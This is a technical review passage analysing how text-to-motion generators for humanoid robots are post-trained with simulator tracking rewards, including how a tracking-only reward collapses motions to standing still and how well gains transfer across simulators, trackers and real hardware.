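The training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from a language-model project called DeepSeekMath. Its main purpose is to decide whether a reward is good or bad for the prompt in question. A reward of 1 means little for "a person stands still" but a lot for "a person does a cartwheel". PPO, the algorithm that Muratore and colleagues used, trains an additional network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without this network and compares each output with others for the same prompt. For a group of G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

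Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes an output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

This example uses a group of four motions for the jumping prompt, with invented distances from the text. With only the tracking reward, two motions score 1 and two score 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Adding text alignment at the weights above makes the combined reward 10 times the tracking reward minus twice the squared distance. The four rewards are then 6, −2, −2 and −8, with a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of about 4.97.

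| Generated motion | Tracking reward | Squared distance from text | Advantage, tracking only | Combined reward | Advantage, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean jump | 1 | 2 | +1 | 6 | +1.51 |
| Jump that ends in a fall | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −0.10 |
| Standing still | 1 | 6 | +1 | −2 | −0.10 |
| Stumble that ends in a fall | 0 | 4 | −1 | −8 | −1.31 |

When the reward measures only tracking, training reinforces standing still exactly as much as the clean jump. Adding the other term makes standing still slightly less likely and leaves the clean jump as the only motion that training reinforces.

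The update itself is deliberately cautious. Let ρᵢ be the probability of output i under the current model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. For each output, GRPO maximises

min(ρᵢ · Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · KL

The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so once an output's probability has moved that far in the desired direction, moving it further in the same update doesn't increase the objective. The KL term penalizes drift from the original model, and its weight, β, was 1.0 in these experiments.

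Dividing by the standard deviation has two side effects that matter here. One is that multiplying every reward by the same number changes nothing, so only the ratio of the two reward weights, 5 to 1, affects the advantages. The other is that rare results count for a great deal. With a pass or fail reward and a share p of successes in the group, the advantages are

√((1 − p)/p) for a success and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failure

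If one motion in 20 succeeds, it gets an advantage of 4.36, so the model can learn from a rare success. If 19 succeed, the single failure gets −4.36. Each failure is therefore still strongly penalised when almost every motion passes, and the pressure to pass disappears only when all 20 get the same result. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a guide to these methods, describes this as a bias towards prompts whose answers vary little in correctness. It adds that some researchers have proposed dropping the division by the standard deviation, though this means learning less from prompts where only a few answers are right.

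### Results in two simulators

Yue and colleagues ran this post-training on two motion-capture datasets, CMU with 5,458 sequences and AMASS with 13,145, and evaluated the models on test sets from each. Both datasets are part of MotionX, so prompts that were new in post-training may not have been new to the original model.

The table compares RLPF with the original "base" model and two forms of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy recorded motions and receives no reward. One version used all the training data, and the other used only motions that the tracker could follow, the filtering route described earlier. The table gives success rates in both simulators and the gain transfer from Isaac Gym to MuJoCo, with gains measured from the base model.

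| Model | CMU, Isaac Gym | CMU, MuJoCo | Gain transfer | AMASS, Isaac Gym | AMASS, MuJoCo | Gain transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 | 0.43 | – | 0.48 | 0.45 | – |
| Fine-tuned, all data | 0.36 | 0.30 | – | 0.40 | 0.40 | – |
| Fine-tuned, filtered data | 0.57 | 0.41 | none | 0.51 | 0.46 | gain too small |
| RLPF-MA | 0.95 | 0.75 | 62% | 0.92 | 0.63 | 41% |
| RLPF-TA | 0.97 | 0.61 | 33% | 0.90 | 0.66 | 50% |

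For RLPF-MA on CMU, success rose by 52 percentage points in Isaac Gym and by 32 in MuJoCo, so the gain in MuJoCo was about 62% of the gain in Isaac Gym. Both gains are far larger than those from filtering the training data, which on CMU raised success by 14 points in the simulator used for filtering and lowered it by two in the other.

However, between 38% and 67% of the gain disappeared in MuJoCo. The gap appeared after training in Isaac Gym. The base model had scored the same in both simulators on CMU and only three points lower in MuJoCo on AMASS, so MuJoCo is not simply harder. The MuJoCo test changes only the physics. It keeps the same success rule and the same tracker, a student policy that itself learned in Isaac Gym.

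Some of the missing gain may be evaluator exploitation, but some may be ordinary sensitivity to changed physics. The base model's successes are probably easy motions that pass in any simulator, while the successes added by training may be motions the robot can barely complete. A small change in physics would then make many of them fail. The reward does little to prevent this, because a motion that stays 0.49 m from its reference earns as much as one that stays within 0.05 m.

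The position errors don't settle the question. On CMU, the average error at key points of the body dropped from 0.88 to 0.23 m in MuJoCo with RLPF-MA, and from 0.18 to 0.13 m in Isaac Gym. The 0.88 m average is well above the half-metre limit, so it almost certainly includes time after the robot had failed. The MuJoCo error therefore depends heavily on how many robots fell, which the success rate already measures.

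The ranking of the two RLPF models also reverses between Isaac Gym and MuJoCo on both datasets. On CMU, RLPF-TA was two points ahead in Isaac Gym and 14 behind in MuJoCo. On AMASS, RLPF-MA was two points ahead in Isaac Gym and three behind in MuJoCo. A developer who chose the model with the higher score in the training simulator would have picked the one that did worse in MuJoCo each time. Chance could easily explain the two-point leads, since it would take roughly 740 test motions per model to tell 0.95 from 0.97 reliably. Yue and colleagues don't report the size of their test sets, error bars, or how much the results vary between training runs.

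### The model that learned to stand still

The paper's most informative experiment removes the alignment reward and keeps only the reward for tracking success. The resulting model had a 99% tracking success rate on AMASS in both simulators, but it is the generator mentioned earlier that mostly just stands.

Two measures of motion quality show the failure clearly. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and recorded motions, and lower values are better. R@1 is the share of descriptions for which the correct motion ranks first among the candidates. Recorded human motions reach an R@1 of only 0.37 on AMASS, so even a perfect generator is unlikely to get close to 1.

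| Model, on AMASS | Isaac Gym success | MuJoCo success | Gain transfer | FID | R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.48 | 0.45 | – | 1.79 | 0.22 |
| RLPF-MA | 0.92 | 0.63 | 41% | 3.34 | 0.28 |
| RLPF-TA | 0.90 | 0.66 | 50% | 4.47 | 0.26 |
| RLPF without alignment | 0.99 | 0.99 | 106% | 41.97 | 0.07 |

The model trained without alignment has the highest gain transfer, even though its motions don't follow the instructions. Its gain transfer exceeds 100% because the base model's success rate was slightly lower in MuJoCo than in Isaac Gym. The pattern is the same on CMU. Without alignment, success was 0.91 in Isaac Gym and 0.90 in MuJoCo, a gain transfer of about 98%, but FID rose from 2.35 to 32.53 and R@1 fell from 0.24 to 0.09.

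On CMU, the broken model, which makes the robot stand still, compared better with the other models in the second simulator. It scored 0.91 in Isaac Gym, below RLPF-MA and RLPF-TA, but 0.90 in MuJoCo, well above both. Anyone who used MuJoCo as an independent check and picked the model with the highest score would have chosen the broken one.

A second simulator can't detect this failure because both simulators correctly model a G1's ability to stand. The error is in the scoring rule, which ignores the prompt, and the MuJoCo test uses the same rule. Changing the physics penalises motions that depend on its details, and standing depends on them less than almost anything else a humanoid can do. High gain transfer in tracking success is therefore good evidence that a motion doesn't rely on one simulator's errors, but it provides no evidence that the motion matches the prompt.

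A little arithmetic shows how the collapse can start. Suppose the generator answers a jumping prompt with a standing motion one time in ten and with a jump otherwise. Standing always passes, and 40% of the jumps do. Overall, 46% of the motions pass, so in a large group a pass has an advantage of about 1.08 and a failure about −0.92. Standing motions always get 1.08. Jumps get, on average,

0.4 × 1.08 − 0.6 × 0.92 ≈ −0.12

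Training therefore makes standing more likely and jumping less likely, even though many of the jumps succeed. As standing becomes more common, the average reward rises, so an ordinary jump scores even further below average. The KL penalty opposes this drift because the base model usually didn't stand still, but the penalty evidently wasn't strong enough. Mao and colleagues use a similar penalty to keep their generator within the range where its reward is valid, but when a reward ignores the prompt, standing still is already within that range.

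Training with the alignment reward but no tracking reward lowered tracking success on CMU from the base model's 0.43 to 0.32 in Isaac Gym, and from 0.43 to 0.24 in MuJoCo. This confirms that the tracking reward produced the gain in feasibility. Closer agreement with the text seems to make motions harder for the robot to track, so the two rewards conflict.

### Whether the semantic scores are independent

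With alignment restored, the RLPF generator clearly doesn't collapse to standing, but how well it preserves meaning is less certain because the measures of meaning may come from the same encoders as the reward.

Yue and colleagues don't specify whether the reward and the metrics use the same networks, but they probably do. For their metrics, they follow the 2022 paper that introduced HumanML3D, a widely used dataset of motions with descriptions. Their formula for training the reward encoders is the same as in Mao and colleagues, who took their encoders from that 2022 paper. If Yue and colleagues did the same, the networks are identical or at least closely related.

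One metric, multimodal distance, would then be almost identical to the training reward. It is the average distance between the embedding of a generated motion and that of its description, and the text alignment reward is the negative square of this distance. With RLPF-TA on CMU, multimodal distance improved from 4.17 to 3.65, close to the 3.54 of recorded human motions. Yet R@1 fell from 0.24 to 0.21, compared with 0.29 for recorded motions, and FID worsened from 2.35 to 8.23. We would expect this pattern if training improved the measured distance more than the match in meaning. For instance, a generator could move its motions closer to every description, which would reduce the distance without making the correct description easier to identify.

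The evidence is mixed, though. On AMASS, both RLPF models improved R@1, and on CMU, RLPF-MA raised it from 0.24 to 0.26. FID got worse for both models on both datasets. Motion alignment may contribute, because a reward based on squared distance favours an average motion over the variety of ways to perform an action. Yue and colleagues say that RLPF preserves diversity, but their tables have no separate measure of it.

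The possible overlap doesn't weaken the standing-still result, because the model without alignment was never trained against the encoders, so their scores are an independent measure of it. The metrics are therefore more convincing evidence that this model failed than that RLPF-MA and RLPF-TA succeeded.

Semantic scores can be checked with a second evaluator or with human judges. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *IRG-MotionLLM*, trained a different motion generator with GRPO and both alignment terms, using the HumanML3D encoders. It still outperformed its base model when they scored it with a second evaluator. Mao and colleagues asked people to compare motions generated from new descriptions, and their system clearly beat the previous best. Alignment rewards of this kind can therefore produce improvements that show up in other evaluations, at least in animation. Neither study used a tracking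 reward, so neither shows how well motions still match their descriptions when the generator must also produce motions a robot can track.

Even if the encoders are reliable, they score the motion that the generator produced, before retargeting and tracking, so the reward doesn't measure whether the robot's own movement still matches the text. The half-metre limit does little to catch a mismatch. Suppose the tracker leaves out a wave, so that one hand ends up 0.6 m from where it should be. If the rule averages over the same 14 body parts as the retargeting, that hand adds only about 0.04 m to the average. The robot would pass, and the generated motion would still score well for waving. Researchers can fix this by scoring the executed motion, as Memmesheimer and Behnke did for their system, which uses the deployed controller to select motions and involves no training.

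### Evidence from the real robot

Yue and colleagues ran their policy and generated motions on a physical G1, but they report only pictures and videos, with no success rate. On the project page, they show RLPF beside the fine-tuned model on six prompts, including jumping jacks, a jump with a spin, arm stretches and a single step forward. Such videos can show that a motion is possible on hardware and let a viewer check whether it resembles the prompt, but they can't show how often the robot succeeds, because the researchers chose which ones to publish.

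The comparison is also favorable to RLPF, because on CMU and AMASS the model fine-tuned on all the data had a lower success rate than the untouched base model in both simulators. Counting falls for the base model and for RLPF on randomly drawn prompts would give a much better measure of the gain on hardware. Yue and colleagues cite earlier work that found MuJoCo closer to reality than Isaac Gym, so the MuJoCo scores are the better forecast. Based on those scores, RLPF would be a substantial improvement, but the robot would still fail on a quarter to two-fifths of prompts.

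### A reward from a different tracker

The generator might also have learned the quirks of the tracker that gave the reward, and testing in MuJoCo can't rule this out because it uses the same tracker. One ablation offers some evidence against it. Yue and colleagues trained another generator with rewards from PHC (Perpetual Humanoid Control), a tracker built for simulated characters. PHC needs information that only a simulator has and so can't drive a real robot, so they tested the new generator's motions with the ExBody2-style student, which had played no part in that generator's reward.

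On CMU, this generator scored 0.91 in Isaac Gym, compared with 0.95 and 0.97 for the generators rewarded through the student. Its gain over the base model was 0.48, about nine-tenths of theirs, so most of the improvement from RLPF was not specific to one tracker. In MuJoCo it scored 0.65, between RLPF-TA's 0.61 and RLPF-MA's 0.75. Text match did not decline much, and on AMASS its R@1 of 0.30 and FID of 1.84 were better than those of both RLPF models.

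Yue and colleagues use the experiment to argue for taking the reward from the tracker that will run on the robot, since switching trackers lowered the score by a few points in Isaac Gym. That is sensible advice for building a robot, but the small size of the loss matters more for judging whether the generator exploits the tracker that rewards it. It suggests that the larger losses in MuJoCo come more from the different physics than from exploiting one tracker.

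This doesn't settle the question, because Yue and colleagues don't report how often the motions succeeded under PHC itself, so readers can't compute how much of the gain transfers from one tracker to the other. The two trackers may also share blind spots, and both would presumably reward standing still. The experiment also treats each tracker as fixed. In the version of RLPF for a 2026 computer-vision conference, Yue and colleagues alternate between training the generator and training the tracker. *GenTrack* (2026) also updates both, so in both methods the tracker that gives the reward changes along with the motions it scores.

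## Changing the tracker that gives the reward

The RLPF generator learned from a single frozen tracker. Some other projects also freeze the tracker but combine its results with different requirements. Another project trains the tracker alongside the generator (co-training) and takes the reward from a lagged tracker, a copy saved in the previous round.

A precursor used a learned estimate of the tracker's reward. Serifi, Grandia and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Motion Diffusion Model*, froze a tracker for a small two-legged robot and trained another network, the critic, to predict from a short window of motion how much reward the tracker would go on to earn. A simulator gives a score, but no convenient way to calculate how a small change in the motion would alter it. A neural network provides this, so they could add the critic's prediction directly to the generator's usual training loss:

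loss = usual loss − β · Σₜ v(mₜ)

Here v(mₜ) is the critic's prediction for the window of motion at time t, and β is a small weight.

Training raised the critic's score, which Serifi and colleagues call "Realism", from 8.73 to 9.56. However, the generator trained on this same score, and human recordings adapted to the robot reach only 6.77. Their simulations are better evidence, because the tracker's average error in root rotation fell from 4.13 to 2.34 degrees when it followed the new motions. The simulations therefore support the critic's predictions for this tracker, but they don't show whether another tracker would benefit.

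### Ranking motions with DPO

*PhysMoDPO* (Zhang, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) runs the tracker itself but uses the results only to rank motions. Its generators are diffusion models, which produce a motion by removing random noise in steps. For each text prompt, the generator makes 12 motions. A fixed tracker, trained with the established DeepMimic method, then makes a simulated human-shaped character follow each one.

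The rewards measure how closely the character follows the generated motion, how little its feet slide, and how well its movement matches the text. When a prompt also specifies a path for certain joints, such as a hand, a fourth reward measures how closely the character follows that path. The text reward scores the movement the character performs, whereas RLPF scored the generated motion before the robot attempted it.

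Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, a winner w and a loser l. In its original form, for language models, it minimises

−log σ(β · [log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))])

where p is an output's probability under the model in training, p₀ is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, β is a constant and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser. Diffusion models can't easily calculate these probabilities, so their version of DPO compares how accurately the model and its frozen copy remove noise from each motion.

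The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even when the winner becomes less likely, as long as the loser's likelihood falls faster. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a term that trains the generator to copy the winners. In tests with joint paths, DPO reduced control error only when this term was included. The original generator had an error of 0.200, which DPO raised to 0.235 without the term and lowered to 0.142 with it.

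A motion counts as the winner of a pair only if it beats the other on every reward. If the three rewards for text prompts were unrelated, one motion would beat the other on all three in a quarter of pairs, so 12 motions would still give about 16 usable pairs out of 66.

Standing still is easy to track and involves no foot sliding, so with a weighted sum of rewards it can win even when it doesn't match the prompt. Under the stricter rule, it can't beat any motion that matches the text better, but it will also rarely lose, because few motions are easier to track. Training therefore doesn't reward standing still for being safe, but doesn't directly discourage it either. In a direct comparison, the stricter rule gave an FID of 1.17, against 1.61 for a weighted sum.

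Zhang and colleagues report that the tracking reward alone favoured overly conservative motions and made training diverge sooner. The effect was much milder than in RLPF. After one round, FID was 1.61 with only the tracking reward and 1.17 with all four rewards, compared with 5.82 before post-training. The copying term probably helped, since the original generator had produced all the winning motions, and a single round leaves little time for drift to build up.

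### What carries over to other robots

The main tests use the same tracker as the reward, so Zhang and colleagues also tried the generators, without further training, on other bodies. For the Unitree G1, they used the DeepMimic method to train a new tracker, and they trained new encoders to score how well the motions matched the text. For the H1, another Unitree humanoid, they used a different controller, HOVER.

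| Test | Before post-training | After | Human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text match (R@3), training character | 0.8310 | 0.8517 | 0.8952 |
| Text match (R@3), G1 | 0.7558 | 0.7640 | 0.8475 |
| Control error, training character | 0.1998 | 0.1298 | 0.0536 |
| Control error, G1 | 0.5954 | 0.2918 | 0.1894 |
| Control error, H1 | 0.5121 | 0.2497 | 0.2406 |
| Control error after retraining on several joints, training character | 0.0938 | 0.0923 | 0.0536 |
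| Control error after retraining on several joints, G1 | 0.2372 | 0.2240 | 0.1894 |

R@3 works like R@1 but accepts a correct motion anywhere in the top three. It rose by 2.1 points on the training character and by 0.8 on the G1, a gain transfer of about 40%, though different networks produced the two scores. The gain on the G1 could easily be noise. A gap this small would need about 21,000 prompts per model to reach the usual 95% threshold if each model received separate random prompts, and fewer if both received the same ones. R@2 on the G1 fell from 0.662 to 0.660. The improvement in smoothness carried over better. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, fell by 7% on the training character and 5% on the G1.

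The gains in spatial control look much stronger. Control error fell by 35% on the training character and by 51% on both the G1 and the H1, so the improvement doesn't depend on one body or one tracker. However, ordinary training would have achieved much of it, because it made up for a gap in how the original generator, OmniControl, was trained. OmniControl had learned to follow one joint at a time, while the tests specified paths for a random set of joints. When Zhang and colleagues retrained it on random sets, control error on the training character dropped to 0.0938 without any reward from a simulator. Post-training then reduced the error by less than 2% on that character and by 6% on the G1.

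PhysMoDPO trained another controller for a physical G1, using a method called BeyondMimic. Twenty people watched 80 pairs of videos, each comparing PhysMoDPO with either OmniControl or MaskedMimic, a controller that takes text directly. They preferred PhysMoDPO for how well it matched the text and for its smoothness and stability. This is the paper's most independent test, because the physics, the controller and the judges all differ from those in training. It didn't measure how often the robot falls, and it didn't include a generator that only copies the winners, so it can't show how much DPO added. In simulation on the G1, copying alone reduced control error from 0.595 to 0.461, a little under half of the full improvement.

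### Holding the motion to a recording

A generator can't get away with standing still if training compares its output with a correct answer. A text prompt has no single correct motion, but a video of a person does. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FlowHMR*, post-train a model that recovers a person's movement from ordinary video. They render the training videos from known motions, so they can compare every output with the true movement. The two rewards are

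fidelity = exp(−d / 0.15 m)

tracking = exp(−e / 0.15 m)

where d is the average distance between the joints of the generated and true motions, and e is the average distance between the simulated body and the generated motion. The calculation of e caps the error at 0.5 m for each time step.

The tracker is PHC+, a later version of the PHC controller that Yue and colleagues used for their comparison. It has a recovery mode for falls, which Wang and colleagues switch off so that failures lower the reward. A character that stays within 5 cm of its reference on average gets a reward of 0.72. If it falls halfway through and the error then stays at the cap, the reward drops to 0.16. If the character could get up and catch up, the reward would drop much less, and training would push the generator less strongly to avoid the fall.

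Training uses a variant of GRPO with eight motions per video and keeps only groups that contain both successes and failures. It standardises the two rewards separately before adding them, so neither dominates just because its values vary more.

The table shows tracking success on 4,182 internet clips and position error on RICH, a separate set of 185 recordings with known motion.

| Training | Tracking success | Position error on RICH |
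|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 78.79% | 55.7 mm |
| Tracking reward only | 99.62% | 255.7 mm |
| Fidelity reward only | 73.79% | 57.3 mm |
| Both rewards | 82.47% | 56.7 mm |
| Copying the simulated movements | 80.25% | 70.8 mm |

With only the tracking reward, the model kept the character in place, much as the RLPF generator did without its alignment reward. Adding the fidelity reward prevented this, but the gain was much smaller, at 3.7 points. On RICH, success rose from 90 to 95 of the 185 sequences.

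These success rates are not independent of training, because PHC+ gives both the reward and the test result. A clip passes only if its tracking reward exceeds 0.6, which means an average error below about 7.7 cm. The same threshold was also used to select the motions for post-training. Other measurements don't involve the tracker. The typical depth the body sank into the floor fell from 0.60 to 0.06 mm. In blind comparisons, judges preferred the post-trained model 34 times and the earlier one 19 times, and rated 76 pairs as equal. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time.

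Wang and colleagues also ran the motions on a simulated G1 with SONIC, which had played no part in post-training. FlowHMR succeeded on 77.7% of clips and the best rival on 54.2%. But the comparison leaves out the version of FlowHMR from before post-training, which already led that rival by 16 points under PHC+, so it doesn't show whether the gain from post-training transfers to SONIC. It also includes only the 615 clips on which at least one method succeeded, which raises every method's success rate.

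### Training the tracker as well

*GenTrack* updates the generator and the tracker in turn. Each round works as follows:

1. The generator produces several motions for each prompt, directly in the G1's joint angles.
2. The lagged tracker tries to follow them in simulation, and the results give the generator's reward.
3. The generator trains with a version of GRPO for models of its type.
4. The current tracker trains on equal amounts of human recordings and generated motions, including motions that it can't yet follow.

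The reward is the negative of an execution score S, so lower scores are better:

S = (1 − c) + min(eⱼ, 2) + min(eₜ/0.5, 2) + 0.5 · min(e_d/0.5, 2) + 2 · fall

Here c is the fraction of the motion completed, eⱼ the largest joint error in radians, eₜ the average error in the root's path in metres, and e_d the error in how far the root travels overall. The last term adds 2 for an unexpected fall. If the robot completes a motion with errors of 0.4 radians, 0.1 m and 0.2 m, S is 0.8, and the worst possible score is 8. Unlike RLPF's pass-or-fail reward, this score distinguishes a motion the robot barely completes from one it follows closely.

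The score does not depend on the prompt, so *GenTrack* limits drift with a KL penalty and regular retraining on motions paired with text descriptions. Removing both raised tracking success from 93.55% to 94.62%, but lowered R@1, a measure of how well motions match the text, from 0.782 to 0.749 and more than doubled FID. The reward therefore still favours motions that are easier to execute but match the text less well.

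The lagged tracker stays fixed while the generator trains, but *GenTrack* states that this tracker is "not an independent evaluator". It has the same starting weights and most of the same training as the current tracker, so the two are likely to have similar weaknesses.

The main test uses a frozen copy of the tracker SONIC to run motions generated for 1,024 new prompts. A motion passes if the robot's pelvis stays within 0.25 m of its reference height throughout. The initial generator scored 92.58%. *GenTrack* also trained the generator alone, with rewards from one of two frozen NVIDIA trackers, SONIC or ProtoMotions. The generator scored 90.92% in the main results, where SONIC gave the reward according to the supplement, and 93.95% in another experiment, where ProtoMotions did.

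| Tracker that gave the reward | Success with a frozen tracker | Success with co-training |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions | 93.95% | 93.55% |
| SONIC | 90.92% | 94.43% |

*GenTrack* compares the 93.95% with the 94.43% to show that co-training helps, but the tracker also differs between them. With ProtoMotions, the generator did slightly better when the tracker stayed frozen. With SONIC, co-training was 3.5 points ahead, but this result is less independent because the co-trained tracker started as the released SONIC model and the final score comes from a frozen SONIC.

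However, training with the same tracker as the test didn't guarantee a high score. The generator trained against frozen SONIC did worse than the initial generator when tested with SONIC. This may be because the reward and the test used different scoring rules. Training reduced the average position error of the tracked body parts from 0.410 to 0.363 m, but the test score depends only on pelvis height.

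Small differences in these results deserve caution. The supplement also lists the initial generator at 91.89%, with identical text scores. That is seven fewer successes out of 1,024 than the other reported figure, and the co-trained ProtoMotions version gained only ten successes over that higher figure.

### Did filtering make the motions easier?

A simpler method had the highest success rate. It used the original ProtoMotions tracker to filter generated motions and fine-tuned the generator on those that passed. Under SONIC, 96.97% of the resulting motions succeeded, 45 more than for the initial generator. *GenTrack* argues that this figure is misleading because filtering fits the generator to the biases of one frozen tracker and the motions collapse toward easy ones.

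ProtoMotions did the filtering and SONIC did the scoring, so the argument about one tracker's biases doesn't fit the experiment well. A generator that had only learned the quirks of ProtoMotions would have no advantage under SONIC unless the two trackers shared those quirks. They may share some, but a gain under a tracker that wasn't used in training is normally a good sign. The argument applies more directly to the co-trained SONIC version.

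Easier motions are a better explanation, because a gentler kick is easier for almost any tracker to follow. *GenTrack* cites the lower text and distribution scores as evidence for this, but the changes are small.

| Motions | Success under SONIC | R@1 | FID | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial generator | 92.58% | 0.774 | 0.023 | 36.38 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered motions | 96.97% | 0.771 | 0.028 | 36.26 |
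| Co-trained with SONIC | 94.43% | 0.783 | 0.020 | 36.37 |
| Co-trained with ProtoMotions, no limits on drift | 94.62% | 0.749 | 0.051 | 34.68 |
| Human recordings adapted to the G1 | 91.41% | 0.849 | 0.000 | 36.71 |

After filtering, R@1 fell by about three prompts in 1,024 and diversity by 0.3%. These losses are small, and the scores changed much more when *GenTrack* removed its limits on drift, but they don't rule out a shift to easier motions. A low, slow jump can still match a text prompt for a jump, so a generator could reduce speed and height without losing much R@1. The human recordings passed less often than any of the generators in the table, so a higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean more realistic motion.

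Filtering may also have removed real faults, such as abrupt joint reversals. Comparing speed, jump height and range of movement on the same prompts before and after filtering would help distinguish between these explanations. *GenTrack*'s conclusion is more moderate than its discussion of the results. It describes a trade-off in which filtering gives higher success and lower joint error, while co-training with SONIC gives more accurate body positions and a better match with the text.

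### Training a fresh tracker on the motions

Researchers can also check for dependence on one tracker by training a new one on the generated motions. In an early version of this test, Serifi and colleagues retrained their tracker separately on motions from the original generator and from the improved one. Even after retraining, the robot had trouble with the original generator's motions and lost its balance while lifting an imaginary dumbbell. This suggests that those motions were hard in themselves and not just unfamiliar to the first tracker, though the paper gives only examples and no success rates.

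*PhysibleMDM* (Stölzle, Müller and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test, because no tracker helped to shape its motions. The method leaves the generator unchanged and searches for noise inputs that make it produce more physically plausible motion. A program checks for sliding feet and colliding body parts, and calculates whether the robot's motors and its contact with the ground could produce the required accelerations.

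Such checks can have loopholes too. In one experiment, Stölzle and colleagues penalised a walking character only for sinking into the floor. The optimised character almost never sank, but it floated above the floor in 91.7% of frames. They fixed this by also requiring the feet to touch the ground when they normally would.

The fresh-tracker test used a five-second sequence of two-footed jumping in its original and optimised forms, with a separate DeepMimic-style tracker trained on each. With the optimised version, errors in body position, body orientation and joint position were 16.4%, 11.9% and 7.4% lower, but errors in root position and orientation were 39.6% and 41.3% higher. The robot held its poses better but strayed further from its intended path and heading. Because the test used only one sequence and one tracker for each version, some of these differences may come from chance in training.

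If a newly trained tracker follows a motion well, the motion is feasible in that simulator and doesn't depend on the quirks of the old tracker. Failure is harder to interpret, since the motion may be impossible or the training may have gone badly. Like any test that changes only the tracker, this one can't detect whether the motion fails to match the prompt or the simulator's physics are wrong. Each tracker's error is measured against its own reference motion, so an easier version of the same jump would also give a lower error. Results from a specialist trained on a single jump are also weak evidence of how a general tracker such as SONIC would perform on the robot.

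Testing the new tracker on unseen human recordings would address the problem of easy motions, because a tracker that has practised only easy motions should do badly on hard ones. *GenTrack* includes a similar comparison, although its trackers start from existing models. It trained one copy of SONIC on human recordings plus motions from the initial generator, and a second copy on the same recordings plus motions from the final co-trained generator. On three sets of unseen motions, the first copy's success rates were 85.0%, 78.3% and 45.5%, and the second's were 87.5%, 76.1% and 47.8%. The final generator's motions were easier for SONIC to execute but not clearly better for training it.

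## Choosing motions in simulation and running them on a robot

Best-of-N selection can improve a robot's motions without training anything. Memmesheimer and Behnke use the released generator and tracker unchanged, so any change in the score comes from selection alone. They then ran 177 of the selected motions on a physical G1, which shows how far the simulated score can be trusted.

### From eight candidates to one

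The procedure has five steps:

1. MoMask, a public text-to-motion model, generates eight human motions for a prompt.
2. A retargeting program points the robot's thighs, shins, upper arms and forearms in the same directions as the person's, but keeps the robot's own limb lengths.
3. SONIC tries to follow each motion on a simulated G1 in MuJoCo. The same network later controls the physical robot.
4. A gate sorts the attempts. It rejects falls, and marks a motion "caution" if it starts more than 0.6 radians from the standing pose or moves a joint faster than 8 radians per second. The others pass.
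5. The program keeps the motion with the best gate result. If several tie, it takes the one with the smallest average error in joint angles.

An attempt counts as a fall if the pelvis drops below 0.25 m, tilts more than 60 degrees, or stays more than 0.30 m below its reference for over half a second. The comparison with the reference keeps an ordinary squat from counting as a fall.

### Why the simulated score had to rise

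The same deterministic simulation chooses each motion and judges it, so the score after selection is always the any-of-eight ceiling, the share of prompts with at least one upright candidate. If a motion for prompt j has a chance pⱼ of staying upright, the expected ceiling with N candidates is the average over all prompts of

1 − (1 − pⱼ)ᴺ

Selection raised the upright rate from 83.5% to 89.5% on 200 prompts, and from 80.5% to 89.5% on 4,184 prompts, almost the whole HumanML3D test set.

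A rise like this doesn't show that the simulator is accurate. Suppose a simulator passed 83.5% of motions at random. All eight candidates would fail for only 0.165⁸ of the prompts, or about one in two million, so selection would raise the score to almost 100% without improving the robot's performance.

The real ceiling is much lower because the falls cluster on particular prompts. Of the 33 prompts whose first motion fell, only 12 had another candidate that stayed upright. The other 21 account for 168 of the 282 falls among the 1,600 candidates. Drawing more motions would probably not help much, since three quarters of the gain came from the first four candidates and the gain stopped growing after the seventh. The clustering also shows that the simulator's results aren't random, but a simulator that wrongly failed every deep squat would produce the same pattern.

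Squats and bends make up 13 of the 21 failed prompts. Memmesheimer and Behnke conclude that the generator never produces these motions in a form the robot can execute, but retargeting contributes to the failures too. When they replaced their retargeting program with GMR, the method from *Retargeting Matters*, 11 of the 21 prompts gained an upright candidate. Choosing from both sets of eight raised the ceiling to 95.0%. The tracker may also contribute. *HumanTracker* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested SONIC on new recordings of professional performers, adapted to a humanoid. SONIC completed 93.8% of everyday motions but only 20.1% of those near the ground, such as kneeling, sitting and rolling.

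### Recognising falls and ranking candidates

Memmesheimer and Behnke also tried to choose motions without simulating them. They averaged six features of each generated motion, including how far the trunk leans and how low the pelvis goes, into a single risk score. The score predicted falls well, with an AUROC of 0.90. This means that a randomly chosen fall had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

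Choosing the candidate with the lowest risk nevertheless recovered only a quarter of the gain on the 200 prompts.

| Prompts | First motion | Lowest risk score | Best in simulation | Share of the gain recovered by the risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 83.5% | 85.0% | 89.5% | 25% |
| 4,184 | 80.5% | 84.5% | 89.5% | 44% |

The one-quarter figure is a net gain of three prompts out of a possible 12, so the 44% from the larger set is a better estimate. Even at 44%, the predictor missed more than half of the available improvement.

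A predictor can have a high AUROC and still select poorly, because AUROC here mostly compares motions for different prompts. The 282 falls and 1,318 successes form 371,676 pairs. Only 114 of the falls come from prompts that also had successes, and each has at most seven successes to pair with, so at most 798 pairs, or about 0.2% of the total, compare motions for the same prompt. The predictor could rank all of these pairs wrongly and its AUROC would hardly change. For example, trunk lean helps to distinguish a bow from a wave, but it is less useful for choosing among the eight candidates for a bow, since they all lean forward.

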